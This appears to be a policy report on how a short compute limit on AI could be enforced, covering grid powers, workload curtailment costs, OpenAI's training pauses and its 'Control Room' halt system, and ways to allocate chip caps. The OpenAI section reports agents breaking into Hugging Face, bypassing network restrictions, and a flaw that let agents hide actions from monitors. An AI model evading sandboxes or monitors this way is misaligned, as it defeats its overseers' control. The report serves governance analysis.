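No published account identifies a data centre that an operator ordered onto backup power under the 2026 orders. PJM came closest to giving such an order on July 2, when preliminary figures put its demand at a record 168,158 MW and unplanned outages reached 18,100 MW. According to *July 2026 heat dome events highlight environmental, situational awareness risk factors* (Hanson, 2026), PJM warned large customers around Baltimore and Washington and in Virginia that they might have to switch to backup power within 15 minutes. It never gave the instruction. Paid demand response supplied about 6,113 MW that day, by PJM's preliminary estimate.

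On February 2, more than 100 local organisations in Florida used backup generators to supply about 300 MW. The department's fact sheet says a utility confirmed that hundreds of Publix grocery stores had used their generators, but it doesn't mention any data centres.

The public record may be incomplete, because PJM had to notify the department, not the public. Still, the mandatory switch to backup power is largely untested on data centres. During Winter Storm Elliott, PJM's demand response delivered far less relief than planned, so some sites might not switch within 15 minutes.

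### PJM's plan to cut new data centres first

PJM also wanted a permanent rule that didn't depend on a new federal order each time. It forecasts that demand will grow by 32,000 MW between 2024 and 2030, with data centres accounting for 30,000 MW of that growth, and it expects a shortage of generating capacity from 2027. On August 13 it asked FERC to approve an arrangement called Interim Resource Adequacy Service.

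New large customers such as data centres could connect to the grid before paying for enough new generation to cover their demand, but until they did, they would have to accept cuts when supply was tight. Power Magazine's *PJM Widens Response to Data Center Load as Capacity Shortfalls Deepen* explains that PJM would cut the uncovered part of their load before it called on existing customers in its pre-emergency demand response programme.

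PJM planned to divide each cut among the zones of its grid in proportion to how much new large load each zone had without new generation to supply it, according to the American Public Power Association. Suppose PJM needed a 1,000 MW cut and one zone had a quarter of this load but only a tenth of the region's total demand. That zone would have to cut 250 MW, compared with 100 MW under the usual rule, which divides cuts in proportion to total demand.

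PJM left states and local utilities to decide which customers are affected, as Data Center Frontier's *PJM’s New Data Center Power Equation* describes. It had little choice, because it has no authority of its own to force customers to cut their use, as Ascend Analytics' *PJM's Big Experiment is About to Begin* points out.

### Why FERC rejected most of it

On October 9, FERC rejected the interim service and the rules for customers bringing their own capacity. Under American law, FERC regulates wholesale electricity markets and interstate transmission, while the states regulate sales to final customers, which include most data centres. FERC found that parts of PJM's plan seemed to place duties directly on data centres, dictate which of them would lose power and set a retail rate, according to T&D World's *Largest US Grid Operator PJM Triggers ‘Maximum Gen Alert’*. It also said the plan appeared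 to discriminate against large loads.

PJM therefore can't require its utilities to cut power to data centres before homes, but a state still can. FERC commissioner David Rosner said that data centres without critical functions should lose power before ordinary customers, but only after voluntary demand response runs out. He asked state regulators to set clear rules. Fox 32 Chicago's *Feds reject parts of plan aimed at protecting Chicago electricity customers* reports these remarks.

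Texas could go further because its legislature has power over retail customers and ERCOT's grid lies within the state. PJM operates in 13 states and Washington, D.C., so a uniform rule there could require action by up to 14 authorities. One state could also decline to act in the hope of attracting data centres from the others.

FERC accepts interruptible service in principle. In decisions of December 2025 and June 2026, it required PJM to offer new transmission services for co-located data centres whose operators are willing to limit how much power they take from the grid. Customers choose these services, whereas the rejected plan would have imposed cuts on customers who brought no capacity. The National Law Review's *FERC Takes Further Action on Co-Located Load* (2026) notes that parties were still contesting many of the rates and terms.

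### A registry of large sites

FERC approved a registry of sites that use 50 MW or more, which PJM was due to start on October 12. It records each site's location, its source of capacity and how quickly its demand will grow. A government planning a compute limit could use the registry to find large data centres, although it wouldn't show which companies were renting the chips or what they were using them for.

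Data centres don't always provide even basic information voluntarily. In August, Governor Abbott ordered an audit of every data centre waiting to connect to the Texas grid, after some failed to answer the commission's survey of their power and water use. ERCOT postponed the next stage of its connection study until the audit was finished.

In June, FERC told each grid operator it regulates to justify its rules for large loads or propose better ones. The operators' responses, filed on November 16, deal mostly with connecting new customers rather than with emergency cuts. Howland (2026), in *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*, reports that PJM proposed studying requests from large customers and generators together in a one-year review. Other operators concentrated on flexible demand, rules for customers who bring their own capacity, and clearer costs.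 Flexible connections could put more data centres under contracts that allow curtailment, but the effect will depend on what FERC approves.

### What a power cut does to computing

The main advantage of a power cut is that it affects every tenant of a site at once. The utility can open a switch without knowing who rents the chips, reading their contracts or persuading them to cooperate. A meter records the fall in demand within minutes. If the site has no other source of power, all the chips stop.

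Most large cloud data centres have backup generators to keep computers running when the grid fails, and the federal emergency orders depend on them. When a data centre switches to backup power, demand on the grid falls, but the data centre's customers may notice nothing. Texas's voluntary programme also lets data centres switch to generators instead of reducing computing. A training run could therefore continue at full speed during a cut under either the federal orders or the Texas programme.

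Generators might not keep a site running through a fourteen-day limit. The site would have to keep buying fuel, and pollution permits may restrict how long its generators can run. In its January application, Duke Energy asked the department to let some units operate at full output despite such restrictions. A government that wanted to limit computing could refuse such requests. Developers may also install less backup at sites used only for training, since a stopped run can resume from a checkpoint. This would make a power cut more effective there than at a data centre serving the public.

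On-site power stations are a bigger gap. The Texas wind farm case involved 525 MW of data centres, but the wider site also has 933 MW of gas turbines under construction with no connection to the grid. If those turbines run other data centres at full output, a grid order could cut power to only about 36% of the site's computing. White & Case suggests the 30-minute shutdown rule might encourage more developers to build sites that don't need the grid. A compute limit enforced through the grid would add to that incentive.

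Co-location complicates metering too. The wind farm and its data centre share a settlement meter that records only the difference between the power one produces and the power the other uses. A reading of zero could mean that both are off, or that the data centre is using everything the wind farm produces. An inspector using power readings as evidence of computing would need a separate meter on the data centre.

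Buyers could also stay below the size thresholds by splitting their chips among several sites. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, the 100,000-chip training run in the first section would use 140 MW. Split evenly between two sites, it would draw 70 MW at each, below the Texas threshold. With three sites, each would draw about 47 MW and stay off PJM's registry. Splitting a run can slow it down, but many smaller experiments would be easier to spread across sites.

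A buyer with data centres in several regions could also move the work from one region to another. PJM's October order had no effect in Texas, and none of these powers applies to data centres abroad. The buyer would need spare chips elsewhere, or less important work there that it could postpone, but the largest developers already split their computing among many sites.

### Cutting the wrong work

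Disconnecting a data centre that has no backup power stops training, customer inference and ordinary cloud services together. A partial cut might be worse for a regulator trying to slow training, because a company limited to half its usual power might stop serving some customers and keep its training run at full speed.

The existing exemptions don't solve this problem because they protect facilities rather than workloads. The federal orders exempt a hospital's own generators, but a hospital may keep its patient records in a commercial data centre that also trains AI models. That data centre isn't on the list of exempt facilities, although its operator could argue that it is one of the "other similar facilities". This matters less in a brief grid emergency, because backup power keeps the hospital's software running. An order that also shut down the data centre's backup generators would need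 a way to protect that software.

### Using grid powers to limit AI

None of these powers provides a legal basis for limiting AI because of what a model might do. Under Senate Bill 6, utilities can disconnect large sites during load shedding, and the commission's co-location rules apply to grid emergencies. Section 202(c) requires an electricity emergency. If a company began a dangerous training run when the grid had plenty of spare power, the Secretary would have no shortage to justify an order.

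A government might try to stretch the definition. The May order attributes some of the pressure on PJM's grid to fast-growing demand from data centres, so officials could present a cut in AI computing as a way to save electricity. But they would have to tie the order to an actual shortage, and the 2026 backup orders each lasted about a week or less. In September, a federal appeals court threw out an order that had kept a Michigan coal plant open, calling section 202(c) "essentially a narrow, last-resort backstop" (Hayek, 2026, *Energy Department Orders PJM To Dispatch Units, Backup Power Through Mid-October*). The case wasn't about data centres, but it makes an order with a hidden purpose easier to challenge in court.

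The FRONTIER Act would make this route even harder, because it restricts the use of other laws against catastrophic risk and the Federal Power Act doesn't refer to the bill's emergency section.

Congress could create a separate legal authority to disconnect data centres that break a compute limit, using the shutoff equipment that Texas already requires. To stop the chips, the law would have to cover backup generators and on-site power stations as well as the grid connection. It would also have to give the data centre's operator time to move essential services elsewhere before the utility cut the power.

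## How fast can AI workloads be slowed or stopped, and what does it cost?

Data centre operators can stop AI computing without cutting the power. They can use software to slow a cluster of chips within a minute, and can save and stop even a very large training run within several minutes. Stopping wastes little work, so almost all the cost of a two-week stop comes from leaving expensive chips idle.

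### Ways to cut a workload

The table lists methods from gentlest to harshest. The times are approximate and are measured from when the operator acts, so they don't include the time it takes to decide.

| Method | Time needed | Effect on training | Effect on inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap each chip's power or clock speed | Seconds | Slower progress, no lost work | Slower answers |
| Release some of the chips | Minutes | Loses the time to save and restart on fewer chips | Longer queues |
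| Pause at a checkpoint | Minutes | Loses the time to save and restart | No service; nothing to save |
| Kill the job | Seconds | Loses all work since the last checkpoint, plus restart time | No service; unfinished answers lost |
| Cut the power | Instant, if the site has no backup | As for killing the job, with a slower restart and possible damage | As for killing the job, but for every tenant |

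Software can change a chip's power limit during a job, and the chip slows down to stay within a lower limit. *Turning AI Data Centers into Grid-Interactive Assets* (Colangelo, Coskun and colleagues, 2025) tested this on Nvidia A100 chips, which normally draw up to 400 watts. Small power reductions slowed many jobs only a little, but deeper ones slowed them much more. At medium limits, pretraining slowed more than inference or fine-tuning (further training of an existing model on a narrower set of data).

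A buyer could cut its power by 25% while cutting its computing by less, so an order written in megawatts would allow more training than an order for the same percentage cut in FLOP.

In most large training runs, the chips exchange results after every step, so the whole run goes only as fast as the slowest chip. The operator has to slow all the chips equally, because slowing a tenth of them would leave the rest waiting while still drawing power.

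To release chips from a training run, the operator saves a checkpoint and restarts the job on fewer chips. An operator running inference can stop sending requests to some of the chips and let them finish the answers they have started. If an order halves a buyer's training compute, releasing half the chips is usually better for the buyer than slowing all of them, because the released chips can do other work that the order permits.

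### The price of one stop

An order without warning is equally likely to arrive at any point between two checkpoints, so the buyer loses, on average, half the interval between them plus the time it takes to restart. With *N* chips, a checkpoint interval *T* and a restart time *R*, the expected loss of chip time is *N*(*T*/2 + *R*).

Interrupting a training run on 100,000 chips loses about 42,000 chip-hours on average, given a 30-minute checkpoint interval and a 10-minute restart. At an assumed rental price of $3.38 per chip-hour, that is roughly $140,000. If the order arrives just before the next checkpoint, the loss is about $225,000.

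With notice, a buyer can save a checkpoint just before stopping and avoid losing most of the work done since the previous checkpoint. The notice has to be longer than the save takes. Meta's storage system for Llama 3 could write 2 terabytes a second. At that rate, saving 4 gigabytes of checkpoint data per chip for 100,000 chips would take about three minutes and 20 seconds. Even if the chips did nothing else while saving, the stop would cost about $75,000, mostly for the restart.

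So a training run needs only a few minutes' notice, and the notice saves the buyer only about $65,000. A better reason to give hours or days of notice is that customers who depend on inference may need to find another supplier.

Developers already cope with frequent stops, so one more would make little difference. Meta counted 466 interruptions, most of them unplanned, in 54 days of training its largest Llama 3 model, and training still progressed for more than 90% of that time.

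A power cut would cost more than an ordinary stop because staff would have to restore cooling, networks and servers before restarting the job. If that took six hours, the expected loss would be around $2.1 million.

Leaving 100,000 chips idle for fourteen days would forgo 33.6 million chip-hours, worth about $114 million. That is roughly 800 times the expected loss from an unannounced stop. The site would save about 47,000 megawatt-hours of electricity, worth less than $3 million at $60 per megawatt-hour. A buyer that leases its chips would probably still have to pay rent.

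A cap at half the normal rate would idle about $57 million of chip time. The cost to the buyer falls if the chips can be used for other work, and could be close to zero if the order allows inference and enough customers want it. These figures leave out the value of finishing a model before a rival does, which is probably the cost developers care about most.

### Computing sold as interruptible

Cloud companies already sell computing that they can take back at short notice. Amazon's Spot Instances cost up to 90% less than its standard price, and customers normally get two minutes' warning before Amazon reclaims a machine. Google and Microsoft sell similar products with as little as 30 seconds' warning. The customer's software has to watch for the warning and save its work in time.

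Two minutes would be too short to save the 100,000-chip run at Meta's steady rate, but buyers normally reserve chips for a run that large. Interruptible machines suit smaller jobs that can restart easily.

With these products, a provider can warn customers and take back machines automatically. But a provider usually reclaims a machine because another customer will pay more for it, so the chips keep running. Under a compute limit, the provider would have to leave them idle or check that the next customer's work was allowed.

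Some inference can wait too. OpenAI and Anthropic sell batch processing at half the normal price and promise answers within 24 hours instead of immediately. They could postpone this work for several hours and still meet that deadline, but they could not postpone it for two weeks.

### Trials in Phoenix and London

Emerald AI makes software that adjusts data centres' power use, and has tested it on working AI clusters. Colangelo and colleagues describe its Phoenix trial, which used 256 A100 GPUs in a commercial Oracle data centre. On two days in May 2025, the software cut the cluster's power by 25% over 15 minutes, held the cut for three hours, then returned power to normal without overshooting, as local utilities wanted.

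The researchers labelled each test job with the largest slowdown allowed: none, 10%, 25% or 50%. They chose the labels with industry partners, based on what customers typically expect for each type of job. The software capped power, paused jobs and moved them to fewer chips, but did not apply these measures to real-time inference. It kept every job within its limit across 33 experiments with 212 jobs.

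The labels limited how much the software could slow the jobs. In one of the four job mixes, 14 of the 32 servers ran inference that the software could not slow. If every server drew the same power, the other 18 would have to cut their power use by 44% to reduce the whole cluster's by 25%. The labels in that mix allowed the cluster to lose at most a quarter of its computing, so a full stop would have exceeded every job's limit.

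A later trial in London cut power faster and more deeply, but on a smaller cluster. Williams, Colangelo and colleagues (2026), in *Power-Flexible AI Data Centers*, used 96 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell Ultra chips, which together drew 130 kilowatts (kW). Over five days, the network company National Grid and the research institute EPRI sent 22 requests, some with no warning, containing more than 200 power targets, and the software met every target.

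In an emergency test based on a 2019 lightning strike, software cut a cluster's power use by about 30% within 40 seconds. In other tests, the cut reached 40% in about a minute. The cluster also held cuts of between 10% and 40% for two to ten hours. High-priority jobs kept nearly their full speed because the software slowed or delayed less important ones.

The speed results are encouraging, but they come from the software's maker and its partners. The clusters were also tiny. At 1.4 kW per chip, the 100,000-chip run would draw about a thousand times as much power as the London cluster. A run that fills a whole data centre has no lower-priority jobs beside it to pause, so the operator would have to slow the run itself.

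Williams and colleagues also moved work between regions. When the utility in Virginia faced a winter peak, they shifted 10% of the live inference traffic on an Oracle cluster there to another in Illinois. This relieved the Virginia grid but left the total amount of computing about the same. A regulator who measured power at only one site could mistake such a transfer for compliance with a compute limit.

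### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI twice paused training of its most advanced models in 2026. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, it first stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. It restored a restricted form of code execution fairly quickly, then checked the affected workloads one at a time.

OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It announced this on August 18 in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), when the largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Smaller training runs, evaluations, customer products and other research continued, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*. Forlini describes it as the first time OpenAI had paused any AI development over safety.

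The second pause covered more kinds of work. On September 20, an agent in a training run found a gap in OpenAI's network restrictions and used it to send questions to a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It also decided never to resume training the model involved, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). That decision probably lost OpenAI far more than half a checkpoint interval of training.

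OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal inference on its frontier models on October 1, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents attack its research systems and fixed the weaknesses they found.

The September pause did not cover everything near the frontier. GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI later decided not to release, was not paused, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. Inference without tools could also continue.

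The pauses show that a leading developer can halt its most important training for about as long as a fourteen-day limit and then resume. They are much weaker evidence that a limit on total compute would work. OpenAI stopped particular models and activities, so it could have used some of the freed chips for other research. It also chose the scope and the end date, and no rival had to stop with it. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters in August that it was important to start building tools to coordinate this kind of pacing across companies and countries.

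### Stopping a job in 35 seconds

In September, OpenAI took much longer than it should have to decide to stop an agent. Its August rules said that after a top-priority alert, staff should pause the activity unless they could show within 30 minutes that the alert was false. Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos* reports that the monitoring system flagged the agent within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. But the run did not stop automatically, as it was expected to, and staff were unsure whether to stop it. Someone ended it by hand about two and a half hours later.

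In November, OpenAI announced Control Room, a central system for stopping research jobs. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains how it works. Each job gets an ID number. Whenever the job needs output from a model, it sends the ID to the software running that model, which checks with Control Room before answering. After a halt order, Control Room refuses every new request from that job.

The job stops getting output within 35 seconds of the order. There is a delay because the software caches recent permissions to avoid handling every request from scratch. OpenAI is trying to eliminate the delay.

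OpenAI put the control in the software that runs models because researchers constantly write and change their own job code, and a faulty job might ignore an instruction to stop. After a halt, the rest of the job may keep running, but without further model output (CIOL, *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*).

Halting inference should interrupt reinforcement learning but probably not pretraining. Halting one job also does not reduce total computing if another job takes over its chips.

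Control Room could support a broader limit because models reject all requests from the research jobs it covers if the service fails or somebody turns it off. OpenAI could therefore stop nearly all its research inference with one action. Customer products would continue because they run on a separate system. OpenAI says it can also take those down quickly, but Diario TI notes that the company gives no times.

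The 35 seconds also leaves out the time needed to notice a problem and decide what to do. Monitoring can miss problems. In October the evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported a flaw that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). A compute limit with a fixed start time avoids this difficulty because staff don't have to detect a problem before they stop.

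Even when nothing goes wrong, OpenAI's new safeguards use extra compute and slow its work. OpenAI estimated in August that monitoring adds about 20% to the inference compute it covers, and it acknowledges in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that the new safety requirements slow its releases.

### When data centres drop off the grid

Stopping too many chips at once can endanger the electricity grid. Generators suddenly produce more power than customers use, so they speed up and the frequency rises. Voltage rises too, because less power is flowing through the lines, as NS Energy's *NERC on data centres and grid voltage disturbances* explains. If either rises too far, it can damage equipment or cause a power shortage by making generators disconnect.

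On July 10, 2024, a fault on a high-voltage line in Northern Virginia led data centres to disconnect about 1,500 MW of demand simultaneously, which grid operators had not anticipated, according to NERC's *Incident Review Large Load Loss*. *Data Center Event* (Bauer, 2025) counts about 60 separate data centre connections that each lost between 2 and 85 MW.

The line had six faults in quick succession, none longer than 66 milliseconds. Each cut the local voltage to between 25% and 40% of normal, and the data centres' own protective equipment moved them to backup power. Power Magazine reports that most of the lasting loss of demand, about 1,260 MW, came at the third dip. The demand stayed off the grid for hours. According to Data Center Dynamics' *Virginia narrowly avoided power cuts*, after several faults close together, many of these backup systems don't return to the grid until someone switches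 them by hand.

The grid frequency rose only to 60.047 Hz and settled after four minutes. Voltage climbed to 7% above normal, and operators had to disconnect equipment that was supporting it. The data centres had switched to backup power, so many of the chips probably kept running, but deliberately shutting down the same number of chips would have affected the grid in much the same way.

The incidents have since grown. On February 17, 2025, the same area lost another 1,500 MW according to the American Public Power Association, or 1,800 MW according to NERC's chief engineer, cited in Energy Connects' *Data Centers Pose Threat to Electric Grids, US Regulator Says*. *Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) reports that a line fault at 7:56 a.m. on July 22, 2026, moved about 3,800 MW of demand to backup power, the largest such transfer PJM has experienced. PJM's total demand fell by almost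 4%. Its operators turned down generators and brought the imbalance back within limits in nine minutes, within the 30 minutes NERC allows.

NERC issued an alert in September 2025 recommending that grid companies study large customers more carefully before connecting them. After the July 2026 event, PJM began considering changes to its ride-through standards, according to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM, Dominion Review Large Load Transfer Event*. These standards govern whether equipment stays connected during a brief disturbance. Such standards would prevent accidental disconnections, but they wouldn't stop a company from shutting down its chips on government orders.

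The 100,000-chip run draws only about 140 MW, which a large grid can lose without much trouble. Ordering every developer to stop at midnight would be riskier. If OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 had consisted entirely of H100s, it would have drawn about 2,400 MW, although newer chips do more computing per watt and the fleet is spread across several grids. Data centres in the same area could still cut enough demand at once to repeat the Virginia events.

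The remedy is to reduce power gradually, starting at a different time at each site. If the example run slowed steadily over 15 minutes, as the Phoenix cluster did, it would do 1.8 × 10²² more FLOP than if it stopped instantly, which is less than 0.02% of the whole run. Sites should also restart gradually, because a sudden return of demand can cause a shortage. The operator can halt a dangerous job immediately and let everything else at the site wind down over the 15 minutes.

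## How should a limit be written and divided among buyers?

Operators can halt most AI workloads within minutes, so the effect of an order depends mainly on which workloads it covers. The table compares five kinds of rule a government could use for a fourteen-day limit.

| Form of limit | What it slows | What it leaves alone | Earliest start | What an inspector has to know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
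| Stop on named runs | Those runs | Everything else, including new runs on the same chips | Minutes | Whether the named jobs are running |
| Ceiling on FLOP per run | Runs that reach the ceiling | Smaller runs and all inference | At once, but it may affect no run for months | Each run's total FLOP, and which jobs belong to it |
| Cap on chips or chip-hours per buyer | Whatever the buyer chooses to cut | Whatever the buyer chooses to keep | Minutes to hours | How many chips are running |
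| Inference floor | Training and research | Outside customers' use | Days, if auditors are in place | How much compute serves outside customers |
| Waiting period for new models | Research that would have used the newest model | Training, and research with older models | At once, for future models | When each model finished training, and what it has done since |

### Stopping named runs

Ordering buyers to stop named training runs is the quickest limit to carry out and disturbs the public least. Rodriguez (2026) points out in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* that companies could stop building more powerful models tomorrow and people could still use today's chatbots. But a buyer can move the chips to a run not named in the order.

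In *Coordinated pausing* (2023), Alaga and Schuett tried to deal with this by extending the stop to similar models. Under their proposal, whenever one developer's model failed tests for dangerous capabilities, such as helping to develop biological weapons, all frontier developers would stop training and releasing similar models, restrict access to any already in use, and hold back related research. Developers would then investigate, add safeguards and resume once they had met a safety threshold.

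The scheme had four versions. Developers could pause voluntarily under public pressure, sign a contract with penalties, give a shared auditor the power to call a pause, or obey a legal requirement. Alaga and Schuett thought the shared auditor offered the best balance between benefit to society and what companies might accept. They also worried that an agreement among competitors to stop work could break antitrust law, a problem that a government order should avoid.

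They left open what counts as a "similar" model, which could depend on architecture, size, training data or compute. A government with two weeks to enforce an order needs to settle that definition before issuing it. They also noted that a developer who had fallen behind might want to trigger a pause to catch up.

### A ceiling on each run

Proposed ceilings on training compute differ by a factor of a thousand. The draft *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would ban new runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, which is less than was used to train some models that are already public. It estimates about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for DeepSeek-R1 and 5 × 10²⁴ for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* sets the ceiling at 10²⁷. In its example, the US executive branch would begin by asking companies to stop any new run that might exceed the ceiling,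 and companies would register runs above 10²⁵.

The 100,000-chip buyer in the first section would take 289 days to reach 10²⁷ FLOP, so a fourteen-day order with that ceiling would probably change nothing. The draft treaty's ceiling would stop almost all frontier pretraining within hours.

Even the lower ceiling leaves room for a lot of research, since the same buyer could complete 48 separate runs of 10²⁴ FLOP in fourteen days. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) similarly warns that a developer could avoid limits built into individual chips by splitting a large run into smaller ones. Aguirre would close one gap by counting the compute used to train a larger model towards any smaller model that learns from its outputs. But he would not count trial models that researchers train and then discard, so a company could run as many experiments as it liked.

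The draft treaty deals with this by also restricting research into better algorithms. Those restrictions would take much longer to set up than a two-week order allows. A simpler answer is to add up all of a buyer's training compute, which turns the ceiling into a cap on the buyer.

### A cap on each buyer's chips

A chip cap is the easiest of the five to measure, but it lets the buyer decide what to cut. A company that splits its compute evenly between customers and research, as OpenAI roughly did in 2025, could meet a 40% cut entirely by turning away customers. It would lose revenue for two weeks, which it might accept if it thought its rivals were slowing down.

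A limit can also cap how many chips a buyer may hold over the long term. *AI breakout time* (2026) proposes setting limits so that a skilled team would need at least two to three years to get from the permitted models to dangerous ones. Stronger permitted models and more chips both shorten that time. In the essay's example, allowing GPT-6 with a cap of *N* chips might be about as safe as allowing only the older Claude Fable 5 with a cap of 2*N*. If a more efficient algorithm leaked, the authority would lower the limits. This approach suits a pause of several years better than an emergency order, because it requires estimating how fast a hypothetical team would work.

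### The inference floor

Under a 100% inference floor, any chips not serving outside customers must sit idle. The AI Futures Project regards this as a stopgap until the government has rules that allow training to resume. The two main gaps it sees are that companies might generate training data early and save it for later, and that their researchers would keep finding more efficient ways to run models.

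How many chips a floor would idle depends on how many customers the company has. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips, of which 27,000 serve customers, roughly the split that Gan reports for one frontier lab. A 100% floor would idle the other 73,000. Under a 70% floor, the company could run about 38,600 chips in total, 27,000 for customers and 11,600 for everything else. It would have to idle the rest or attract more customers. This assumes that idle chips don't count towards the total. If they did, the company could comply only by finding customer work for another 43,000 chips.

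For the longer term, the group suggests that companies spend at least 70% of their compute on outside customers and 25% on published safety research, or donate that 25% to safety nonprofits. That leaves 5% for making models more capable. The group assumes that the safety research would produce some capability gains, equivalent to about another 5% of compute.

The publication rule exists because a regulator would struggle to tell safety research from capability research. Most projects mix the two, and the company knows far more about them than the regulator does. If a company has to publish its results and code, it pays the full cost of any capability research it does under the safety heading, while its competitors share the benefit. An auditor then only has to check that the company published the work.

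Requiring companies to publish everything could also make the results less useful, because a company might keep its best models and code out of its safety experiments. The group would therefore start with a safety minimum of only about 5%, which would be tolerable even if companies used it all for capabilities. Companies could withhold code that revealed a model's architecture and ask auditors for further exceptions. If this produced good safety work without much capability progress, the minimum would rise to 25%.

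An AI developer could also get around the limit by having an outside company use the developer's models to generate training data and then buying the data back, since the work would count as customer inference. The group would ban developers from buying AI-generated data or training on customers' data, and would put auditors inside the companies to check.

The group's own modelling shows that fixed percentages add most of their extra time while models are still relatively weak, but extra time would be more valuable later, when the risks are greater and AI systems can help more with safety research. This drawback matters much less for a fourteen-day order.

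### Waiting before using a new model

A waiting period slows the feedback loop in which each model helps build the next. Anthropic has chosen to wait 14 days after training a model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research meant to make future models more capable, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). Amodei calls this an experiment and says the period may grow longer, according to *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026).

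Amodei wants the law to require much more. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes an initial wait of 60 to 90 days for a much more capable model. A qualified agency could extend the wait, and safety work would be exempt. The AI Futures Project suggests a wait of about nine months, so that the public would normally get a model before its developer could use it for AI research. A long wait would also delay a model's chance to sabotage that research or shape its successor to share its goals.

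The delay to research depends on how much the new model speeds it up. If research goes *s* times as fast with the new model as with the old one, a wait of *D* days delays research by *D*(1 − 1/*s*) days. For a model that makes research 1.5 times as fast, Anthropic's 14 days would delay it by less than five days, and Amodei's 60 to 90 by 20 to 30. If the new model barely helps, the wait causes almost no delay, so people who doubt that AI will soon speed up its own development have little reason to oppose the rule.

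A waiting period doesn't reduce computing, because the developer can keep every chip busy, including by training the next model with help from older ones. To enforce the rule, an auditor would need to see how the company was using the new model internally and decide whether that use counted as AI research.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic postponed pretraining its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wants to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft and to improve the model's alignment. Amodei says no security incident prompted the delay. He calls it "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January.

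Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the new one. Anthropic also decides for itself which work counts as safety research during the 14-day wait. The essay accepts that Anthropic delayed something, because the company's October 26 stock-market filing had already disclosed a delay of more than a month, and a false statement there would carry legal risk. The delay is decent evidence that a leading developer will voluntarily give up some time, but an industry-wide rule would need dates that outsiders could check.

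### Compute or capability?

Amodei would rather limit capabilities than compute. According to Diario TI, he wants regulators to block the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds unless safety improves to match, though he proposes no figures. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that OpenAI's leaders proposed flexible limits the same day on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become.

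Capability is closer to what people worry about, but it is harder to measure. *Who gets to set AI's speed?* in The New Indian Express makes this point about Amodei's comparison of an AI speed limit with SALT, the Cold War arms control talks. Satellites could count the missiles that SALT capped, but nobody outside a company can measure its rate of self-improvement. Amodei concedes in his September essay that limits on inputs may be "gameable", and the loopholes above support him. Still, a short-notice order has to limit something inspectors can already measure, and chips are the best candidate. The most workable short limit on training is probably a cap on the chips each buyer uses for anything other than serving customers.

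### Dividing 60,000 chips among five buyers

Suppose five buyers normally use 40,000, 25,000, 15,000, 12,000 and 8,000 chips, and an order allows only 60,000 to run in total. The table shows four ways to divide the 60,000 among the buyers, in thousands of chips.

| Buyer | Normal use | Pro rata | Equal shares, limited by need | Customers first | Pro rata, then trading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 24 | 13.3 | 20 | 36 |
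| B | 25 | 15 | 13.3 | 18.3 | 15 |
| C | 15 | 9 | 13.3 | 8.3 | 9 |
| D | 12 | 7.2 | 12 | 8 | 0 |
| E | 8 | 4.8 | 8 | 5.3 | 0 |

Under the pro rata rule, every buyer keeps 60% of its normal use. This leaves their relative positions roughly unchanged, which should make the order easier for the leading companies to accept. The rule's weakness is that buyers can inflate their baselines, much as some electricity customers have done. If D had raised its recorded use from 12,000 chips to 20,000, its share would rise from 7,200 to 11,100, and it would barely have to cut its actual use. The other four buyers would lose 3,900 chips between them, including about 1,800 from A.

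An equal-shares rule first allots each buyer 12,000 chips. E needs only 8,000, so the remaining 4,000 go to A, B and C. D and E lose nothing, while A loses two-thirds of its computing. A government mainly worried about the largest training runs might prefer this rule. Inflating a baseline also achieves less, since D would gain only 1,000 chips by doing so. But a large buyer can gain by splitting up, which it can't do under the pro rata rule. If A divided itself into two companies with 20,000 chips each, they would get 20,800 between them instead of 13,300. The order would therefore have to treat affiliated companies as one buyer.

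Priority classes put some kinds of work ahead of others. The "customers first" column assumes that the five buyers use 10,000, 15,000, 5,000, 6,000 and 4,000 chips to serve customers. That work takes 40,000 of the 60,000 available chips. The other 20,000 go pro rata to training and research, which normally use 60,000 chips, so every buyer's training falls by two-thirds. B does relatively well because most of its chips serve customers.

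Under this approach, buyers would be tempted to relabel training as customer inference. If A did this with 10,000 of its training chips, it could train on 14,000 chips instead of 10,000, and every other buyer would lose some of theirs.

Tradable allowances let buyers sell their shares to each other. In the last column, D and E sell everything to A, which can then run at 90% of its normal level. The total stays at 60,000, but A, the largest developer, hardly slows down. At the rental price of $3.38 per chip-hour used earlier, 12,000 chips for fourteen days would cost A about $14 million. The real price would be higher in a shortage, but even ten times as much would be small compared with the $1.25 billion a month that Anthropic has agreed to pay for the Colossus data centres.

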